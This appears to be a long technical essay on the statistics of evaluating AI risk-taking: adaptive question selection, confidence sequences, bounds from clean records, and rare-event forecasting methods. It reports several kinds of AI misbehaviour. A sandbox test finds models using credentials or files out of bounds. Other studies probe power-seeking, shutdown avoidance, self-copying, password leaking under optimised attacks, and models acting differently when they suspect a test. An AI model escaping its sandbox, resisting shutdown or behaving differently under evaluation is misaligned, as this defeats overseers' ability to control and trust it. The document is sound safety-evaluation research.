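Asking an AI system about simple lotteries costs so little that asking a few dozen fewer questions hardly matters. Running a few dozen fewer agent tasks would be a meaningful saving, but no simple utility formula predicts how a system will behave in them.

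### Questions chosen from other systems' answers

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates a language model's score on a whole benchmark from a subset of its questions. With no formula available, it learns from earlier models. Its prior assumes that if those models scored alike on two groups of questions, the new model probably will too. At each step the software picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the overall score.

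Testing stops when the estimate has barely moved over a recent stretch of questions and the 95% credible interval is narrower than a width the user sets. The researchers tried widths from 0.5 to 3 percentage points. On seven benchmarks, BayesAME had smaller errors than the competing methods in nearly all cases, even when the new models were clearly stronger than all the earlier ones. The four metrics in these tests measure estimation error and cost, so they don't show how often the interval contains the true score when testing stops.

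Actively selecting questions by information gain can also make the estimate worse when few earlier models are available or their answers were scored only as right or wrong, because many questions then look identical. In these cases BayesAME picks questions at random, as it did with right-or-wrong scores on three of the benchmarks.

All seven benchmarks measure how well models answer, but a risk evaluator could apply the method by scoring each risky choice as 1 and each safe choice as 0. The interval would describe only the lotteries in the pool, not the wider task family, so its width would fall to zero once the system had answered them all.

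### What repeated looks do to an interval

If testing stops once the interval is narrow enough, the sample size adapts to the system's rate of risky choices, which isn't known in advance. With a uniform prior and a target width of 20 percentage points, a system that takes the risky option about 10% of the time needs just under 40 episodes, while one that takes it 50% of the time needs about 93.

The rule lowers coverage somewhat, because intervals for rates are narrowest near zero and 100%. If the first 16 choices are all safe, the test stops with an upper limit of 19.5%. A system with a true rate of 20% has a 2.8% chance of starting this way, and the interval then misses the true rate. These misses alone make up more than half of the 5% that a 95% interval allows.

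Stopping when the result looks interesting does far more damage. Suppose a system's true rate is exactly 50%, and the evaluator computes a 95% interval after every 50 episodes, up to 500. Each interval has about a 5% chance of excluding 50%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 19%. With 20 checks the chance is about 25%, and with unlimited checks an interval is certain to exclude 50% eventually. An evaluator who stops at the first such interval and reports that the system leans towards or away from risk will be wrong too often.

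If the evaluator commits beforehand to ten evenly spaced looks at the data, replacing 1.96 with about 2.56 in the interval formula restores 95% coverage across all ten looks but makes the intervals 30% wider.

Bayesian posteriors don't depend on the stopping rule, because the likelihood depends on the true rate in the same way whether the evaluator fixed the number of questions in advance or stopped arbitrarily. Picking questions adaptively is harmless for the same reason, since each pick depends only on earlier answers. So if true rates follow the prior, 95% credible intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time under any stopping rule. Under the same assumption, among tests that stop because the posterior probability of a rate above 50% has reached 97.5%, at least 97.5% involve a system whose rate is above 50%.

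As with fixed samples, this guarantee holds only on average over the prior. For a system at exactly 50%, about 19% of tests with ten looks would still produce a misleading credible interval. This matters when the evaluator compares successive versions of one model, because the versions may differ very little, and a uniform prior then greatly overstates how common large differences are.

### Confidence sequences

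A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary confidence intervals, which have a separate 95% guarantee at each sample size. Because a confidence sequence's guarantee covers every sample size at once, the evaluator can check the results after each episode and stop for any reason.

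An evaluator can easily build a confidence sequence for a single rate from a uniform prior. After each episode, the evaluator keeps every rate whose posterior density is more than one twentieth of its prior density. At the true rate, the ratio of prior to posterior density behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game that starts at $1. If the fortune cannot go negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the chance of ever excluding the true rate is at most 5%. This bound holds for every true rate, even if the prior describes real systems poorly.

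The price is width. The table compares the two kinds of interval when half of the choices are risky.

| Episodes | 95% credible interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.4 points | ±20.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | ±15.5 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±8.4 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 points | ±4.5 points |

Reaching a precision of ±10 points takes about 274 episodes, nearly three times as many as with a credible interval. A fixed sample reaches a given precision with fewer episodes.

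Confidence sequences are more useful for deciding whether a rate is above some limit. An evaluator who wants 80% power to distinguish a rate of 60% from 50% needs a fixed sample of about 194 episodes. If the system is much bolder and makes 20 risky choices in the first 25 episodes, the confidence sequence already excludes 50% and the evaluator can stop the test.

This construction assumes independent episodes, so when each scenario has several runs, the evaluator can treat the scenarios' rates as the data instead. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives confidence sequences that assume no particular distribution and whose widths still shrink to zero. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a more widely applicable version based on the central limit theorem. Its guarantee is approximate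 and relies on large samples, so it offers little protection to an evaluator who starts checking the results after ten scenarios.

### Where adaptive tests go wrong

An adaptive test is unsuitable for estimating how often a system makes risky choices. Its offers converge on the system's point of indifference, so cautious and bold systems both end up gambling in a moderate share of episodes. To estimate that rate, the evaluator needs scenarios drawn at random.

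Errors in the utility model also affect which questions are chosen. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) simulated risky choices and fitted an expected-utility model to them. When the simulated choices followed expected utility, adaptive questions reached the best-fitting parameters faster than random ones. When the choices followed prospect theory, the model predicted choices across the full set of 200 questions less accurately if it was fitted to adaptive questions than if it was fitted to random ones.

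Simulations of DOSE are more reassuring. When simulated people had power utility, selecting their questions with a CARA model lowered the rank correlation between estimated and true risk aversion only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.75. But the two utility functions are similar, and neither includes the distortion of probabilities found in prospect theory. The evaluator could draw perhaps a quarter of the questions at random to check the fitted model's predictions outside the region the software selected. The evaluator could also start with questions that distinguish between theories, as in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, and estimate parameters afterwards.

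Without quotas, the software may also concentrate on one size of stake. Under CARA with α = 0.01 and the softmax rule, a choice near indifference about a $500 coin flip carries about 19 times as much information about α as one about the $100 flip. Software that can vary the prize will therefore rarely choose small ones. The models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested did not behave as if they had a single α across stakes, so an estimate from large prizes would be of little use for predicting choices about small ones. Setting a quota of questions for each range of stakes prevents this concentration.

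Earlier questions can influence later answers. *Intertemporal Choice Behavior in Emerging Adults and Adults* warns that adjusting offers to a person's previous choices may bias the next ones, and varies its questions at random to reduce this bias. Toubia and colleagues note that people may also misstate their early preferences to get better offers later, though they suspect this problem is more theoretical than real.

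Earlier questions can affect a language model's answers if they are still in its context window, the text it can see when it answers. The model may repeat its last choice for consistency, or detect that the offers are converging in response to its choices. Starting each question in a fresh context prevents both problems, though researchers studying people cannot do this. To measure how a system behaves over a long session, the evaluator has to keep the questions in one context. The choice model then needs a term for the previous choice, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for bandit tasks.

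## Rare and dangerous risk-taking

The most dangerous actions may never occur during a test. A test with no dangerous actions limits how high their rate can plausibly be, but that limit is often much higher than a developer would like.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the dangerous action has probability p in each of n independent episodes. The probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

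(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The Bayesian version is almost the same. With a uniform prior, the posterior after n clean episodes is Beta(1, n + 1), which puts a probability of (1 − p)^(n+1) on rates above p. Setting this to 5% gives a bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)),

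so the uniform prior counts as one extra clean episode.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound | Dangerous actions per million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | just under 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is pessimistic. With a uniform prior, the expected rate of dangerous actions after n clean episodes is 1/(n + 2), so after 2,995 clean episodes the evaluator should expect about 334 dangerous actions in the next million decisions. The probability that the next N decisions are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), or about 0.3% for the next million. The evaluator would need 19 million clean episodes to be 95% sure that the next million decisions will all be clean.

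Putting the rate below 1% takes 473 episodes if the plan allows for one dangerous action, compared with 299 if it allows for none. Developers may be tempted to patch the system after each failure and restart the count. If the patches leave the rate at 1%, each new version still has a 5% chance of passing a 299-episode test, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%.

### How the prior and the scenarios move the bound

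When no events occur, the data provide little information about how close to zero the rate is, so the estimate depends more on the prior than it does for ordinary gambling rates. The table shows the bound after 299 episodes with no events under four priors.

| Prior | Upper bound before the test | Upper bound after 299 clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99% | 0.64% |
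| Beta(2, 18), mean 10% | 23% | 1.48% |
| Beta(1, 999), mean 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.23% |

In the last row, nearly all the reassurance comes from the prior, which has the same effect as adding 998 clean episodes to a uniform prior. Suppose an evaluator uses a more extreme prior, which assigns 50% probability to the system never taking the dangerous action and spreads the rest uniformly over all rates. After 18 clean episodes, the posterior probability of a zero rate reaches 95%, so the upper bound drops to zero. An evaluator who uses an informative prior for a safety claim should therefore also report the bound from a uniform one.

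Correlated scenarios make a clean record even weaker evidence. With 1,000 clean episodes from 20 scenarios run 50 times each, the bound for the wider task family depends on how the dangerous action clusters.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All episodes are independent | 0.30% |
| Scenario rates follow a Beta distribution with ρ = 0.3 | 1.9% |
| The design effect for ρ = 0.3 leaves 64 effective episodes | 4.6% |
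| Each scenario triggers the action always or never | 13.9% |

The two middle rows differ because the design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, which is only a rough guide to the probability of observing no events. The evaluator can't tell from the clean record which row applies, because ρ can't be estimated when every outcome is the same. The evaluator has to take a value of ρ from similar tests or count scenarios instead of episodes. A clean record on 299 independently drawn scenarios, each run once, gives a bound of 1% without any assumption about ρ.

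### Anthropic's sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's sandbox test of November 2026, described earlier, shows what a large test can establish when the behaviour does occur. Help Net Security reports results for five models on more than 1,800 scenarios. The table assumes exactly 1,800 independent scenarios per model and a uniform prior.

| Model | Scenarios with out-of-bounds use of credentials or files | 95% credible interval |
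|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4–4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6–4.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19.2–22.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36.8–41.3% |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 amounts to three or four scenarios, and the probability that Mythos 5.2 has the lower true rate is only a little over 60%. Distinguishing a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% with 80% power would take about 121,600 independent scenarios per model by the two-proportion formula, nearly 70 times as many as Anthropic used. If both models faced the same scenarios, a paired comparison would need fewer, but still about 36,500 even if their results had a correlation of 0.7, the top of the range Anthropic reported for benchmark questions.

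By the same formula, distinguishing Opus 5.5's 3.3% from Mythos 5's 39% takes only 17 scenarios per model. The normal approximation is rough for such small counts, but Fisher's exact test with 20 scenarios per model would detect this gap almost 80% of the time. The evaluation had far more scenarios than it needed to show that Mythos 5.2 escapes less than Mythos 5, but far too few to rank Mythos 5.2 against Opus 5.5. It had barely enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from a model with a rate of 4.9%, so the difference from Sonnet 5.5 is fairly clear.

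These figures would be less precise if many scenarios were variations on a few designs. With 100 templates and ρ = 0.3, the 1,800 scenarios would be equivalent to about 295 independent ones, and the interval for Mythos 5.2 would widen to roughly 1.7–5.8%. The intervals also don't account for any change in behaviour when a model suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for barely estimating this effect.

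### Forecasting from near misses

If Mythos 5.2 had committed no violations in all 1,800 scenarios, the upper bound on its violation rate would have been 0.17%, or 1,700 violations per million similar scenarios. Reducing the bound tenfold by direct testing takes ten times as many scenarios. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs fewer scenarios because it uses how close the system came to failing in each scenario.

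Their method starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. Two scenarios may both look clean after one run although the system would misbehave in one of them once in 1,000 runs and in the other once in a billion. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Draw m queries from the distribution expected in deployment and estimate the elicitation probability pᵢ of each.
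2. Convert each probability to a score, ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ), which rises with pᵢ.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all queries would score above each one.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The upper tail of these distributions is roughly exponential, so the logarithm of S falls in a roughly straight line.

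Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 scenarios and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. For simplicity, this example fits the line to these two points only. Between the one-in-100 level and the one-in-1,000 level, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter. Because the line is straight in ψ, −log p falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in scenarios.

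| Scenarios in deployment | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

The forecast depends heavily on a few scores. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 scenarios would be 5.9% instead of 2.1%.

Besides the highest elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold and the aggregate risk, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which is the chance of at least one bad output when the system answers each query once. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a bad output, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

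### How large the forecast errors were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used the results of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In a separate experiment, closer to risk-taking by agents, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They did this with up to 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer writes for an application.

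The next table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Each error is an average taken on a logarithmic scale and then converted to a factor.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful output | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries likely to elicit a harmful keyword | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
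| Chance of at least one specific harmful output | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

An estimate with an 11-fold error would be useless for comparing two similar systems, but it may be good enough to tell whether a behaviour will occur a few times in deployment or thousands of times. The typical error in estimating the highest probability of a harmful output fell from about 105-fold with 100 evaluation queries to 22-fold with 1,000. Underestimating this probability is worse for safety than overestimating it, and the method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

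In the system-prompt experiment, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no system prompt in the evaluation set had raised that probability above 50%, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the normal fit. This advantage was modest, and these are the cases where an evaluator most needs a forecast.

For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model's token probabilities. An agent can delete a database in many different ways, so an evaluator would have to estimate each elicitation probability from repeated runs. Running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would take 100,000 episodes, and a scenario with a true probability of 0.1% would still usually show no events. Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and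 in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. They suggest saving runs by dropping queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

### When the tail assumption fails

Extreme value theory does not guarantee an exponential tail. A more general model, the generalised Pareto distribution, gives the probability that a score already above a high threshold u exceeds it by more than y as

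P(ψ > u + y | ψ > u) = (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

As *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, σ sets the scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is. The straight line corresponds to γ = 0, in which case the score rises by 4.6σ from the one-in-1,000 level to the one-in-100,000 level. The rise is 9.9σ if γ = 0.3 and 2.5σ if γ = −0.3. An evaluator can estimate γ from ten scores, but the estimate's standard error is about 0.3, so these three cases are hard to distinguish.

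Jones and colleagues leave estimating the uncertainty of their forecasts to later work. A Bayesian analysis would put priors on γ and σ and report a credible interval for the forecast. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) develops such an analysis for data like financial returns. It also notes that the generalised Pareto model is only approximate at any fixed threshold, so even these intervals depend on an imperfect model.

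A worse problem arises if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built such a case with a small language model that had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Without any attacks in the test, the scores reflected only ordinary prompts, so the forecast was too low. More sophisticated curve fitting would not help, because scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks.

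The failure also occurs with natural inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability, for any one prompt, that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

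Their analysis also helps to explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than not. The highest score in a test is usually rarer than its rank suggests, which makes the fitted line too steep. With ten scores and the standard way of assigning ranks, the forecast is therefore too high on average even if the tail is exactly exponential. A heavy tail or a missing kind of input biases the forecast downward, so an evaluator can't rely on this overestimation as a safety margin.

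Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, rather than changing the forecast, so that the model's highest risk scores lie close to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the safeguard, the error fell but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

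### Making rare actions more frequent in the test

Another way to measure a rare action is to make it common and correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations towards those seen in harmful answers. They then sample k outputs from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's rate as

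p̂ = (1/k) Σ wᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 250 of 500 outputs are harmful and the unsafe version was 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each counts as 1/5,000 of an event, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have shown nothing.

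Across tests of harmful answers, flattery and fabrication, the estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison for harmful answers excluded requests that had produced no harmful output in 10,000 direct samples, so it gives little evidence about much rarer events. If the unsafe version seldom produces the kind of harm that the original model would, the estimate is usually too low, with no sign of the error in the sample.

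Angell and colleagues used these estimates to measure how much wording matters when the behaviour is rare. They had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, an open model, rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewrite. Even thousands of runs without a harmful answer on one wording are therefore weak evidence about another wording.

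Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers by models that do not reason first. For an agent, each episode's importance weight is the product of one probability ratio per step. Over a long task, these products become so uneven that a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

Splitting methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without needing the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep the most severe fraction of their test prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the top 10% and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet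 4.6. But they measured only excessively long or repetitive output, on artificial prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. A risk evaluator would need a graded measure of severity, such as how much money an agent puts at stake, because a yes-or-no measure can't show which of the prompts that miss the target came closest to it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. The method samples only from the original model but keeps moving the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

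All these methods produce harmful behaviour on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation because, they argue, causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. This objection is strongest for agents with access to real systems and much weaker for text that nobody acts on.

The best estimator also depends on whether overestimating or underestimating does more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small language models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned exactly zero. The paper's own splitting method often did best when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but a method that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

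## How precisely language models' risk-taking has been measured

The first studies of risk-taking in language models borrowed their methods from experiments on people. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave each of three commercial models the same three series of lottery choices 300 times and treated every run as a separate human subject.

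Later studies tested more models and varied the questions more, but most still rely on many repeats of a few scenarios. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested 50 models on five tasks. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models three pairs of gambles in many different forms. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compared six models at different stages of training, and *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play poker.

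| Study | Models | Scenarios | Repeats | Quantity estimated | What the uncertainty describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 3 | 3 series of lottery choices | 300 | Risk preference, loss aversion and probability weighting | New runs of the same choices |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 50 | 5 tasks, three of them at three stakes | 100 | Average answer on each task | New runs of the same prompts, and new models in some regressions |
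| Ge and colleagues | 20 | 324 questions from 3 pairs of gambles | 10 | Choice rates and prospect-theory parameters | New runs of the same questions |
| *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* | 6 | 13 questionnaire items, and random lotteries | 20 for the questionnaire | Questionnaire score and utility function | New runs of the questionnaire, and new lotteries of the same kind |
| Rong and colleagues | 6 | Randomly dealt poker hands | 30 blocks of 100 hands in most conditions | Share of hands entered or raised | New blocks of hands in the same game |

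### Repeats, scenarios and models

Jia and colleagues chose 300 runs because experiments on people's financial decisions rarely have more participants than that. Repeated runs of one model vary only through sampling noise, so an interval computed from them gives no information about other lotteries, whereas an interval computed from 300 people with different preferences describes a wider population. Jia and colleagues found that the models were generally risk-averse and loss-averse and overweighted small probabilities. Strictly, this finding applies only to the three series of choices tested and to models that are now long out of date.

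The 324 questions in the study by Ge and colleagues also come from only three pairs of gambles, presented in different framings, formats and option orders. Of these questions, 288 show simulated past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. Each model answered every question ten times, giving 3,240 answers per model. The models fell into two groups. Among the leading models, choice rates correlated above 0.8 within each group and mostly at 0.6 or less between the groups. Reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

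Three pairs are too few to determine a risk parameter, however. The study uses the utility function x^σ, where σ below 1 means risk aversion, with a second parameter γ that distorts probabilities. For GPT-5.1, the estimate of σ is 0.87, but its 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35. The gambles themselves suggest how an interval could exclude its own estimate. When the outcomes were gains and the probabilities were stated, GPT-5.1 chose almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would, which means preferring

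- a 33% chance of 100 to a 34% chance of 96,
- an 80% chance of 5,000 to a sure 3,500, and
- a 20% chance of 4 to a 10% chance of 7.

An agent with σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81 has all three of these preferences, and so does one with σ = 1.33 and γ = 1.16. The fitting software can return either pair of values, and repeating the same questions would not distinguish them. Adding a choice between a sure 50 and a 50% chance of 100 would, because the agent with σ = 0.87 takes the sure 50 while the agent with σ = 1.33 gambles.

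*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* generates its lotteries at random, so its intervals can apply to new lotteries of the same kind if the fitted utility model is roughly right. The researchers tried a wide range of utility functions and tested how well the best one predicted choices in lotteries they had held back. It predicted 94% of choices for Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and 70% for the same model before that training. For a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it predicted 60%.

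Low predictive accuracy can mean that every utility function tested was wrong, or that the model chooses inconsistently. If a model picks its usual option in only 60% of repeats, even the best utility function cannot predict more than 60% of its choices. Repeating some of the lotteries several times would distinguish between the two explanations.

The poker study comes closest to drawing a new scenario for every episode, because the software deals the cards at random. Rong and colleagues also analyse blocks of 100 hands instead of single hands, since decisions within a game may be related. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands and the three most cautious models entered 18–23%. If hands are independent, a sample of 3,000 gives half-widths of about 1.8 points at a rate of 45% and 1.4 points at 18%. The win rates are consistent with independence,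 since their standard deviation between blocks was 3.5 to 4.2 points and independent hands would produce about 3.7.

GPT-5.4 became bolder when it played against a mix of other models instead, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more cautious. The other four models showed no statistically significant change. But with 30 blocks in each setting, the comparison had 80% power only for changes of about 3 points or more, so these four may have changed by less than that.

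Claims about language models in general require the model to be the unit of analysis. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They estimate that a 10% increase in a model's ethics score lowers the amount it bets in one task by $0.81 out of $10. The regression uses 2,131 answers but clusters the standard errors by model, which gives only five clusters. With so few, a critical value of 2.78 from the t distribution is more appropriate than 1.96. This widens the 95% interval from $0.41–$1.20 to roughly $0.25–$1.36.

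### A re-analysis of 50 models on four tasks

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each of their 50 models has a stable "risk persona" across tasks and stakes. They report the mean and standard deviation of every model's answers, which is enough to check how well the tasks agree. Besides asking the models to describe themselves as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, the study used four tasks with numerical answers:

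- **Questionnaire:** rate your willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- **Bet:** choose how much of $10 to stake on a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake, with a 67% chance of losing it.
- **Six lotteries:** choose one of six options, from a sure 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.
- **Investment:** divide money between a stock index fund and government bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10.

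The re-analysis assumes that a model's 100 answers to each prompt are independent and that the 50 models are independent draws from a wider population. The second assumption is generous, because many of the models are versions of the same few.

Sampling noise is negligible. In the betting task, the variance of the 50 model averages is 4.31. The variance of a single model's answers averages 5.70, so noise contributes 5.70/100, or about 0.06, to the variance of the averages. The variance of the true averages is therefore τ² = 4.25, and the shrinkage weight on a model's own average is 4.25/4.31, or 99%. The weight also rounds to 99% for the other three tasks. Each average is therefore an almost perfect measure of how that model answers that prompt.

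But the averages for different tasks are only weakly correlated across models.

| | Bet | Six lotteries | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Bet | | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Six lotteries | | | 0.22 |

With 50 models, the 95% interval for the highest correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.54. Two Llama 3.2 models have identical published figures on three tasks, which looks like a copying error, but leaving out one of the models changes no correlation by more than 0.01. Baichuan2-7B-Chat has an average questionnaire score of exactly zero, far below every other model's. Without it, the questionnaire's correlations rise to 0.21, 0.08 and 0.32, which are still low.

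RakutenAI-7B-chat gave the same answer in all 100 runs of each numerical task, so its intervals have no width. But it was the fourth most cautious of the 50 models on one task, where it staked $1 of the $10, and the second boldest on the other, where it put 8 out of 10 into the index fund.

The next table shows how the number of repeats in the betting and investment tasks affects the half-width and the correlation the study would be expected to find. The half-width is for a model with typical variation between answers.

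| Runs per model and task | Half-width for the average bet | Correlation between bet and investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±$4.68 | 0.15 |
| 10 | ±$1.48 | 0.28 |
| 100 | ±$0.47 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | ±$0.15 | 0.31 |

The first few repeats help because noise makes any agreement look weaker than it is. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 narrows the interval for the bet to about a third of its width but does not change the correlation.

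Measuring a general disposition takes more tasks. Suppose each task score is the sum of a general tendency shared by all tasks and a part specific to that task. If the scores have a variance of 1, the general tendency has a variance equal to the average correlation r between tasks, and the specific part has variance 1 − r. Averaging K tasks divides the specific part by K, so the shrinkage weight becomes

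w = r/[r + (1 − r)/K].

The average of the six correlations is 0.135. With four tasks, the weight w is 0.38, and the standard deviation of a model's general tendency falls by only about a fifth after 400 answers. A weight of 0.8 would take 26 tasks, or 19 if Baichuan2-7B-Chat is excluded. These numbers are rough because, with 50 models, the average correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.02 and 0.25. The evaluator would need 12 tasks if it were 0.25 and almost 200 if it were 0.02.

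Some of the disagreement may come from how the models interpret the questions. "Win two and a half times the amount you bet" can mean a profit of $2.50 on each dollar, which gives an expected gain of about 16 cents per dollar. It can also mean a total payout of $2.50, which gives an expected loss of about 18 cents. A risk-neutral model would stake everything under the first reading and nothing under the second. To measure risk-taking, an evaluator should state the final amounts and check that the system can calculate them.

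### Whether there is one disposition to estimate

The case for a stable disposition is strongest within a single task. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100, the models' new ranks correlated with their original ranks at 0.67 to 0.97. In their regressions, models' self-descriptions also predicted behaviour in the expected direction wherever the relationship was statistically significant. But a statistically significant relationship can still be too weak to predict what any one model will do.

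Even two ways of asking a model about itself can conflict. Zephyr-7B-Beta described itself as risk-averse in 99% of its answers but had the highest questionnaire score of all 50 models, 8.11 out of 10. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* also found a gap between self-report and choice. All six of its models scored as "average" on the 13-item questionnaire, but their lottery choices fitted utility functions of different shapes.

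If one disposition lay behind all the tasks, changing it should shift the results on every task in the same direction. The fine-tuning experiment tests this. The table uses 100 answers per task to compare the original Mistral 7B with a version trained only on examples of helpful answers.

| Task | Original | Trained to be helpful | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (0–10) | 6.28 | 7.02 | +6.3 |
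| Bet ($0–10) | 5.65 | 4.71 | −3.1 |
| Six lotteries (1–6) | 4.50 | 2.00 | −14.4 |
| Investment (0–10) | 5.84 | 6.92 | +6.6 |

Each change is far larger than the noise between repeats. The model took more risk on two tasks and less on the other two, and its answers described it as risk-averse every time. Training on all three kinds of example, however, lowered all four scores, and this version bet nothing even when instructed to be risk-loving. So some interventions shift risk-taking broadly and others have mixed effects across tasks, but an evaluator who used only one task could not tell which kind had taken place.

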